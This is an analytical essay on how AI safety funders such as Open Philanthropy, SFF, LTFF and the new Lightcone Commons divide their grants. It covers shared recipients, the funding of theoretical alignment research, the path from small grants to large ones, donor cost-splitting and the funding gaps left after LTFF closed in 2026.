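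The true overlap is probably larger, since these six come mostly from a sample of half a year's grants. But several of the larger funder's biggest recipients are missing from SFF's list, including Redwood Research, Epoch AI and BlueDot Impact. The table covers the four shared recipients with the clearest figures from both funders.

| Recipient | Open Philanthropy | SFF | Share of SFF money from the Main and Freedom tracks |
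|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $35.35 million | $919,000 | 8% |
| GovAI | $7.2 million | $756,000 | 1% |
| Oxford AI governance group | $5.4 million | $311,000 | 4% |
| PIBBSS | $1.7 million | $1,014,000 | 100% |

The Main and Freedom Recommenders directed 84% of SFF's money that year but gave almost nothing to the three organizations with the largest grants from Open Philanthropy. Nearly all of SFF's support for these three came from the Fairness track and the synthetic Recommender that averages everyone's ratings. FAR.AI got $676,000 from the synthetic Recommender alone. It could get that much only if a good number of Recommenders saw some value in funding it, even though few made it a priority.

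The difference looks more like a division of labor than a deep disagreement. Recommenders rate the value of an organization's next dollar, which is lower when the organization has a large grant from another funder. The Main track gave FAR.AI $313,000 in 2024 but only $63,000 in 2025, the year Open Philanthropy committed more than $35 million to FAR.AI. However, the largest of Open Philanthropy's grants that year dates from September, and the Recommenders may have finished by then. The Main track also had new Recommenders, who may have thought less of FAR.AI.

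Funders sometimes openly divided the cost of supporting a recipient, so a small grant can come from a funder that thinks highly of the recipient. When LTFF supported David Krueger's new laboratory at Cambridge in 2021, it thought SFF would probably want to fund Krueger too. The two agreed that the first $120,000 of any money from SFF would go back to LTFF, according to EA Funds. In the same round, LTFF gave the think tank Rethink Priorities a quarter of what it requested, because the fund manager guessed that this was LTFF's fair share.

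More money would have made SFF's portfolio slightly more like Open Philanthropy's. In the simulation with an extra $15 million, five of the six shared recipients would have received about 15% of the addition, while all six received 12% of the original money. If SFF's evaluators had rejected Open Philanthropy's choices on principle, a larger budget would not have increased those recipients' share.

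### Theoretical alignment research

Theoretical alignment research uses mathematics and careful argument to work out how very capable AI systems would behave and how to make them safe. It doesn't always require experiments on current models, and it needs little equipment, so many types of recipient can do it. The three funders treated it differently.

LTFF made a grant to Wentworth in May 2021, and its managers approved another $50,000 later that year for six months of general research (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *December 2021*). They referred the second grant to a private funder because such open-ended work might go beyond what a charity could pay for. They also gave Aysajan Eziz $45,000 for a nine-month apprenticeship with Wentworth. They knew little about Eziz but wanted more people to work on Wentworth's research.

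By 2025, SFF was recommending $258,000 for research led by Wentworth. It supported several others who do similar work.

| Recipient | Main | Freedom | Average of all Recommenders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $251,000 | $195,000 | $147,000 | $593,000 |
| John Wentworth | $108,000 | $120,000 | $30,000 | $258,000 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network, two projects | $43,000 | $161,000 | $40,000 | $244,000 |
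| David Lorell | $80,000 | $110,000 | $40,000 | $230,000 |
| James Payor | $105,000 | $34,000 | $63,000 | $202,000 |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory | $47,000 | $71,000 | $22,000 | $140,000 |

These grants total $1.67 million, or about 5% of the round. Adding Timaeus, the Topos Institute and the Live Theory project, which also do theoretical work, would raise the share to nearly 7%. Both figures exclude MIRI because its general support also pays for other things.

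The Main and Freedom tracks gave much more similar shares of their money to theory than to MIRI. The recipients in the table got 4.2% of the Main track's money, 4.9% of the Freedom track's, none of the Fairness track's and 9.6% of the money allocated according to the average. Their share was largest where one enthusiastic Recommender could not have secured the money alone, so several Recommenders must have valued this work. MIRI's leaders probably helped these recipients in the Main track, since they know this kind of research well, but the Freedom track gave theory a slightly larger share without them.

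Open Philanthropy was more cautious in its 2025 call for technical research. Of the 21 areas it listed, it starred eight as favorites, left ten unmarked and put a dagger beside three to show that it would set a high bar for them. Open Philanthropy encouraged applicants with several interests to avoid these three, which were:

- conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI
- entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems
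- language models designed to be much easier to understand

The call welcomed some kinds of theory without marking them with a dagger. One starred area was using a model's internal structure to estimate the probability of behavior too rare to find by testing. The call also welcomed theory about why models generalize well or badly, which had neither mark. Both topics concern the neural networks that companies already build. Research like Wentworth's, which seeks concepts that would apply to many kinds of mind, is closer to the areas with daggers.

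Open Philanthropy evidently thought that basic theory mattered. In its call, it argued that many current safety methods would probably fail once AI systems became capable enough, and that trusting superhuman systems seemed to require fundamental research toward a more principled theory. It acknowledged that such research often takes years or decades to produce useful techniques, which is a reason for caution if transformative AI is near, but thought there might still be time. The high bar is surprising if this was all it believed about the subject.

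Funders' lack of expertise in some areas probably explains part of the difference between portfolios. Open Philanthropy told applicants that its list leaned toward areas its evaluators knew and was not a ranking of the most important research. A grantmaker later said that the team's theory grants had depended heavily on one colleague's knowledge.

A funder can still support theory without expertise in it. LTFF gave Vanessa Kosoy $100,000, half of a two-year stipend, to work on a mathematical approach to alignment. MIRI paid the other half. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated the grant, had read little of the central work and had found nobody who could explain it simply, so he relied on good references and on Kosoy's contributions to other discussions.

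An evaluator can also fund an approach they doubt. Habryka strongly disagreed with the direction of most of Alexander Turner's alignment research, which included attempts to prove when AI systems would seek power. Habryka nevertheless approved $220,000 for another year and thought the grants to Turner were probably among LTFF's best in recent years. Turner's approach had seemed likely to fail but produced more insight than Habryka expected, and Habryka especially wanted to reward work that proved an evaluator partly wrong.

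This way of choosing grants depends on knowing which people to trust, so it works better for researchers whom the evaluators or their friends already know. It is also easier to defend for a $100,000 stipend than for a $5 million institute. Because LTFF's grants to individuals were small, its managers may have found it easier to fund theory they couldn't fully assess. Grant size explains this better than recipient type, though, since a small grant to a professor would have carried the same risk.

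Belief and expertise are also hard to separate because funders choose their evaluators. In 2020, LTFF recruited two managers with backgrounds in AI safety and strategy, partly because it expected more good applications in those areas (Long-Term Future Fund, *September 2020*, 2020). Their expertise then shaped which grants it could judge. Open Philanthropy's limited knowledge of conceptual research may likewise have resulted from years of caring more about experiments.

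Recipient type explains less of the difference over theory. Open Philanthropy's call accepted proposals from professors, nonprofits and individuals with a project, and held them all to the same high bar in the same areas. SFF found theorists both among individuals and in small organizations. Theory needs little equipment, so a funder that likes it can easily support people who work alone or in very small groups. In that case, the choice of subject influences the type of recipient.

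Wentworth's open-ended grant in 2021 is a partial exception. Funding an individual's general research raised a legal question that a general support grant to a charity would not have raised, and without a private funder Wentworth might have had to propose something narrower. By 2025, Wentworth could receive general support through Lightcone Infrastructure, a charity, so being an individual no longer limited Wentworth's choice of problems. None of the theorists in SFF's table was funded at a university, so the table can't show whether a professor with the same money would have chosen similar problems.

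## Do small grants lead to larger ones, or do some applicants suit no funder?

If the funders divide the work among themselves, a grantee should be able to move from one to the next. An individual would get a small grant to try an idea. If the idea worked and other people joined, the new nonprofit would get general support, then a large grant to expand once it had proved itself. On this view, LTFF, SFF and Coefficient Giving paid for different stages of the same process.

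When EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF), it argued that large grants to established organizations depend on the small grants that got those organizations started. It cited Nan Ransohoff's estimate that wealth from AI could add $37–100 billion a year to what donors intend to give. Since organizations take time to build, small grants made now would help determine how much of that money the field can use.

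The same argument gives a large funder a reason to leave the first stage to others. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Effective Altruism Grants project update* reports that the centre's early small-grant program distributed £600 per hour of staff time, and estimates that Open Philanthropy distributed about £20,000 per hour.

Funders also sometimes referred applicants to each other. In late 2021, LTFF referred two grants totaling $110,000 to private funders, according to Bergal and colleagues.

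### Four organizations over time

Public records allow a rough test. The table follows three AI safety organizations and one policy group that stayed small for years.

| Organization | Earlier funding | Later funding |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | $177,000 from LTFF in July 2021 | $7.2 million from Open Philanthropy and $756,000 from SFF in 2025 |
| FAR.AI | At least $313,000 from SFF in 2024 | $35.35 million from Open Philanthropy and $919,000 from SFF in 2025 |
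| MATS | Grants from Open Philanthropy in 2022, through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | At least $639,000 from SFF in 2024 and $289,000 in 2025 |
| Balsa Research | About $100,000 in a typical year | $280,000 in 2025 |

GovAI is a weaker example of a small grant leading to larger ones than it seems. It had started with other funding and was already a research center at Oxford when LTFF helped it become independent.

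FAR.AI received support from both SFF and Lightspeed Grants in 2023, two years before its largest grant. But Open Philanthropy had already funded research projects at FAR.AI in July 2024, so it didn't need SFF's 2024 grant to notice the organization.

MATS reverses the expected order, in which smaller funders come before larger ones. The largest funder supported it within about a year of its start in late 2021, and SFF was still supporting it years later. LTFF also supported it early on.

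Balsa Research works on US shipping law, not AI safety, but its record shows how an organization can stall. It started in June 2023 and had essentially one employee until May 2026, according to its fundraising letter in Mowshowitz (2026), *Giving Tuesday*. The $100,000 it usually raised each year roughly covered its basic costs. Only the larger sum it raised in 2025 let it hire a full-time analyst, and it now wants $650,000 to keep growing. For almost three years, its donors gave it enough to survive but too little to test whether it could do more, even though Zvi Mowshowitz, a repeat SFF Recommender, was helping it raise money.

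These histories show that small grants often come before large ones, but not that the small grants were necessary. FAR.AI might have won its $28.7 million without SFF, and GovAI might have found another way to leave Oxford.

### Why counting successes misleads

Manifund's *Trace*, a database that collects records of AI safety grants from public sources, now makes such histories easier to follow. But a list of grants leaves out people who never got one. It also doesn't show whether a project whose grants stopped had failed, finished or found other income.

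Suppose a fund makes 100 first grants of $43,000, LTFF's lifetime average, and five of the recipients go on to build large organizations. Someone who studies only those five will see that they all began with a small grant, but will miss the 95 grants that didn't lead to a large organization. If three of the five would have succeeded anyway, the fund made the difference for two. It spent $4.3 million in total, or $2.15 million for each of those two. Crediting the fund with all five would put the cost at $860,000 each.

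Even $2.15 million might be a low price for another organization like FAR.AI. EA Funds says it expects most of TAIF's grants to achieve little or nothing and a few big successes to make up for the rest. That may be right, but a fund judged by a few successes can nearly always point to some. It would be better to track everyone who received a first grant in a given year, along with the applicants who narrowly missed one.

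Those who miss out are the large majority, as figures from four programs show.

| Program | Applications | Funded | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightspeed Grants, 2023 | About 600 | 95 | 16% |
| ACX Grants, 2025 | 654 | 42 | 6% |
| grantmaking.ai, first $1 million | 581 | 33 | 6% |
| Alignment Project, first round | More than 800 | 60 | Under 8% |

ACX Grants, run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, covers many subjects besides AI. The Alignment Project, led by the British government body UK AISI, is a pooled fund for alignment research. Many people apply to several programs, so a rejection from one doesn't mean nobody funded them.

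A rejected applicant may still be suitable for funding. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) told rejected applicants that many of them had great ideas, and that the program sometimes lacked the money, couldn't evaluate a proposal deeply enough or had a conflict of interest. One Lightspeed evaluator found $15–20 million of requests that met the standard of earlier SFF and LTFF grants, but expected to have only $5–10 million to give.

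Luck also affects who gets the chance to apply. In early 2019, LTFF had already closed its application form when a single donor unexpectedly gave it about $715,000, so it reopened the form for two weeks, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019).

### Work that never becomes an organization

Critics of the stages argument can accept all three AI safety histories and still object that the stages suit only work that grows. A theorist who lives on $100,000 a year may need the same amount in ten years. That person will never be ready for a $5 million grant, and most of the money is in large grants. In 2025, very little of Open Philanthropy's or SFF's money went directly to individuals. An individual who wants a larger grant may have to start an organization and spend much of each week managing it.

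A defender of small grants can reply that a good grant doesn't always need to lead to another. The recipient may answer the research question, publish the result and take a job. John Wentworth also went from LTFF funding to SFF funding without founding an institute, although SFF withdrew its latest recommendation for him in 2026.

Prizes are another way to fund people who don't want to run an organization. Max Harms manages a small fund for research on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. The fund awarded $75,000 for existing work to about two dozen researchers in roughly a dozen teams (Harms 2026, *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*). That averages about $3,000 each, though one researcher, Rubi Hudson, received $14,000. Harms deliberately passed over famous contributors, including Wentworth, in favor of people who weren't yet well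 known. Prizes suit people without an organization because the judges can look at the finished work. But researchers must cover their living expenses until the prize arrives, and $3,000 is less than two weeks of a typical LTFF stipend.

The stages may also influence which ideas get a first grant. A small funder that wants its grantees to raise more money later has a reason to pick projects that larger funders already like. SFF's rules create this incentive by giving Speculators bigger budgets when Recommenders later value their grants. EA Funds says it wants to create opportunities that future donors can expand, which favors ideas that can use a lot of money.

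In *Dan Braun's Shortform* (2026), the researcher Dan Braun complained that job and funding incentives are biased against ambitious safety research. He wanted to celebrate people who had taken such risks and failed, including those whose ideas had looked hopeless to many others from the start. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that he was glad some ambitious work had happened, but thought mechanistic interpretability had probably been bad for the field overall because of what its researchers could have done instead. If Shlegeris is right, some ambitious work should stop receiving funding. But a funder can't easily tell in advance which work that is, and if every funder applies the same test, they will all make the same mistakes.

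EA Funds accepts applications from anyone because funders who start from their own view of what should exist will miss projects nobody thought to ask for. It expects a meaningful share of TAIF's best grants to be ones it wouldn't have known to solicit. Open applications help unusual ideas get considered, but evaluators still decide which to fund, and they know which projects will be able to raise money next year.

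### One large funder at the last stage

Coefficient Giving supplied roughly 70% of the money that Manifund recorded for 2025. An organization that wants tens of millions of dollars therefore has few alternatives, and founders may start adapting to Coefficient Giving's preferences years before they apply. Small funders with different tastes can help unusual groups get started but can't finance the groups' growth.

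This dependence can be awkward even when the funder behaves well. Redwood Research investigated a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that involved OpenAI's agents. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan (2026), *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. The grant helps Redwood stay independent of the AI companies it investigates, but relying on it would make it hard for Redwood to disagree publicly with Coefficient Giving.

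Coefficient Giving can fairly reply that it didn't push anyone else out, and some of the new donors it hoped for are arriving. The Alignment Project has £27 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. According to *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, by the Astralis Foundation, the foundation and Macroscopic Ventures offered about $10 million in 2026 for work on how countries other than the US and China can help make AI safe, with most grants between $100,000 and $2 million. Grants of that size are useful to a group that has outgrown its first one. But the funders chose the subject, so applicants must again fit their work to a funder's priorities.

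New money may also bring new conflicts of interest. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's money, about a fifth. Stan reported in September 2026 that the next wave of funding, $40 billion a year, depended on two stock market listings. Anthropic has since gone public, as Chen noted in November. Anthropic and OpenAI employees may soon be among the field's largest donors, and their fortunes depend on companies that some grantees criticize. Having more donors will reduce each one's power, but donors who all got rich from the same industry may overlook the same problems as others in it.

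### How 2026 changed the stages

LTFF, the fund best known for first grants to individuals, closed in August 2026. That year, Coefficient Giving committed large sums to organizations that barely existed yet. A senior scientist with the right idea can now skip small grants entirely. The progression from small grants to larger ones matters most to newcomers without a reputation, who usually can't skip it.

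Moskovitz now also gives through SFF and Lightcone Commons, so an applicant whom Coefficient Giving turns down can still get some of his money from evaluators with different tastes.

SFF's evaluators struggled with the number of applicants. Mowshowitz, an SFF Recommender, wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the 2026 round had more than 200 applications left after the first filter. Recommenders were supposed to spend about 30 hours on the round, or about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz spent more time than that, sometimes several times more, and still felt short of time.

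Mowshowitz expects the new donors to do worse if left to themselves. They will be busy people with expertise in other fields, and will tend to miss small and strange projects and give to safe, easily understood organizations or to cautious intermediaries that all make the same mistakes. He hopes Lightcone Commons can prevent this, though he has a stake in it as one of its paid evaluators.

### Who applies to Lightcone Commons and who evaluates

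Individuals, charities and companies can apply to Lightcone Commons from almost any country, though its founder, Oliver Habryka, warns that sending money to Russia or India is nearly impossible. The form has four required parts, covering the work, the use of the money, the people involved and practical details. Applicants can keep editing it after they submit. If an individual's work counts as charitable, the platform provides fiscal sponsorship, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply*. SFF applicants have to find their own sponsor first.

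The platform also imported recent applications to LTFF, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, and evaluators can recommend people who never applied. One application can therefore reach many donors, which should help applicants who suit some funder but don't know which one.

The evaluators Lightcone Commons named at its launch include Mowshowitz, Habryka, former LTFF head Caleb Parikh, Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. None was listed as a university researcher. In SFF's rounds, the Fairness track's evaluators gave universities far more than the other tracks' evaluators did, so this panel may well favor recipients outside universities. However, donors can bring their own evaluators.

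Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, so one who directs $5 million would earn $100,000. This may attract good people who would not evaluate grants for free, but it also rewards evaluators for winning donors' trust, which isn't quite the same as choosing well. Unlike SFF's Recommenders, evaluators don't have to look at every application and can keep to subjects they know.

Anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year can join as a donor. Donors rank projects or evaluators in the order they want to fund them, and can change their minds or leave until they commit at the end of the round. No donor can block another's grant.

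### How donors split the cost

Lightcone Commons is meant to solve a problem missing from the stages argument. Investors want to buy into a good company early, when shares are cheap, but donors want to give last. If someone else pays for a project first, donors can spend their own money on things that only they care about. So each funder may wait for another to fund the first stage.

Suppose Ines is giving away $10 million and Karl $5 million. Ines thinks a project should get up to $100,000, and Karl thinks it should get up to $150,000. The table shows what each pays.

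| Arrangement | Ines pays | Karl pays |
|---|---|---|
| Ines gives first | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Karl gives first | $0 | $150,000 |
| They use Lightcone Commons | About $66,700 | About $83,300 |

Each would save $100,000 by letting the other go first, so both may wait while the project runs out of money. On the platform, they split the part that both want to fund in proportion to their budgets. Ines has twice as much to give, so she pays two-thirds of the first $100,000 and Karl pays one-third. Karl then pays the remaining $50,000. He pays more than Ines, despite his smaller budget, because he values the project more.

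The rule works only if donors are honest. If Ines pretended not to care about the project, Karl would pay the full $150,000 and she would save $66,700. Mowshowitz admits that people can game the system somewhat but thinks the others would notice. That seems plausible for a few donors who know each other, but less so for hundreds of newly rich strangers.

The platform plans a round every three months, which is still too slow for someone whose money runs out next week, so donors can give trusted people a budget for immediate grants. If one of these grantors gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round awards to the project goes back into the grantor's budget. Grantors therefore have the same incentive as SFF's Speculators to back projects that the evaluators will like later.

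### The first round

At launch, the donors' tentative contributions totaled more than $24 million. Tallinn offered $10 million if others gave as much, and Moskovitz offered about $5 million. LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund planned to give about $2 million each. By the start of November, the expected total had grown to about $45 million.

Lightcone Commons has since decided the grants and published a report on the round. Each donor decides whether to make its grants public, so a list of recipients may be incomplete. A single round can't show whether the platform will keep supporting people who never start an organization. That will become clear from how many of them get renewals in 2027 and later.

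In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* (2026), Nathan Young wrote that the field might be back in a period of "freewheeling regranting" like 2022, when FTX's foundation let many people hand out its money. Young asked which of the 2022 grants had done the most harm and what Lightcone Commons could do to make this period go better. Having many independent evaluators helps unusual applicants, but it also gives a bad project more chances to find one supporter.

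### Who funds LTFF's old applicants now?

Other funders have more than replaced LTFF in number of grants. By November 2026, BlueDot Impact had made 1,276 grants, compared with about 820 in LTFF's entire history. But BlueDot's average grant of about $7,200 would cover only 26 days at a stipend of $100,000 a year. A grant of that size can pay for computing power, travel or a short project, but it usually can't support someone for the six months or more that LTFF's researchers often needed.

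Manifund's regrantors make grants of a similar size, averaging about $15,000, though some of the platform's grants are much larger. Approval can be very quick because it takes only one regrantor. But the applicant has to find a regrantor who likes the idea, which is easier for someone who already knows people in the field.

TAIF makes grants of the right size, but it opened with only about $1 million. That would pay for 23 grants of LTFF's average size, while LTFF usually made 100 to 200 a year. TAIF hopes to raise much more. Its scope is also narrower than LTFF's, and for now it supports work on biological and nuclear risks only where they involve AI.

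| What LTFF paid for | Main sources in December 2026 | How well they cover it |
|---|---|---|
| A short course, trial project or small experiment | BlueDot, Manifund | Well |
| The first months of a new organization | TAIF, Lightcone Commons, Coefficient Giving | Probably better than before |
| Six to twelve months of independent research | TAIF, Lightcone Commons, some Manifund regrantors | Uncertain |
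| A third or fourth year of independent research | Lightcone Commons | Very uncertain |
| Work on biological risks unrelated to AI | Lightcone Commons, SFF | Uncertain, and outside TAIF's scope |

Experienced independent researchers face the largest funding gap. BlueDot's small grants suit people at an earlier stage, and TAIF mainly wants people who are starting something new. Tegan McCaslin and Joe Collman each applied to LTFF three times, and its managers could compare each new plan with the earlier results. Today, such a researcher's best option is probably Lightcone Commons, whose evaluators include Habryka and Parikh, who both used to choose LTFF's grants.
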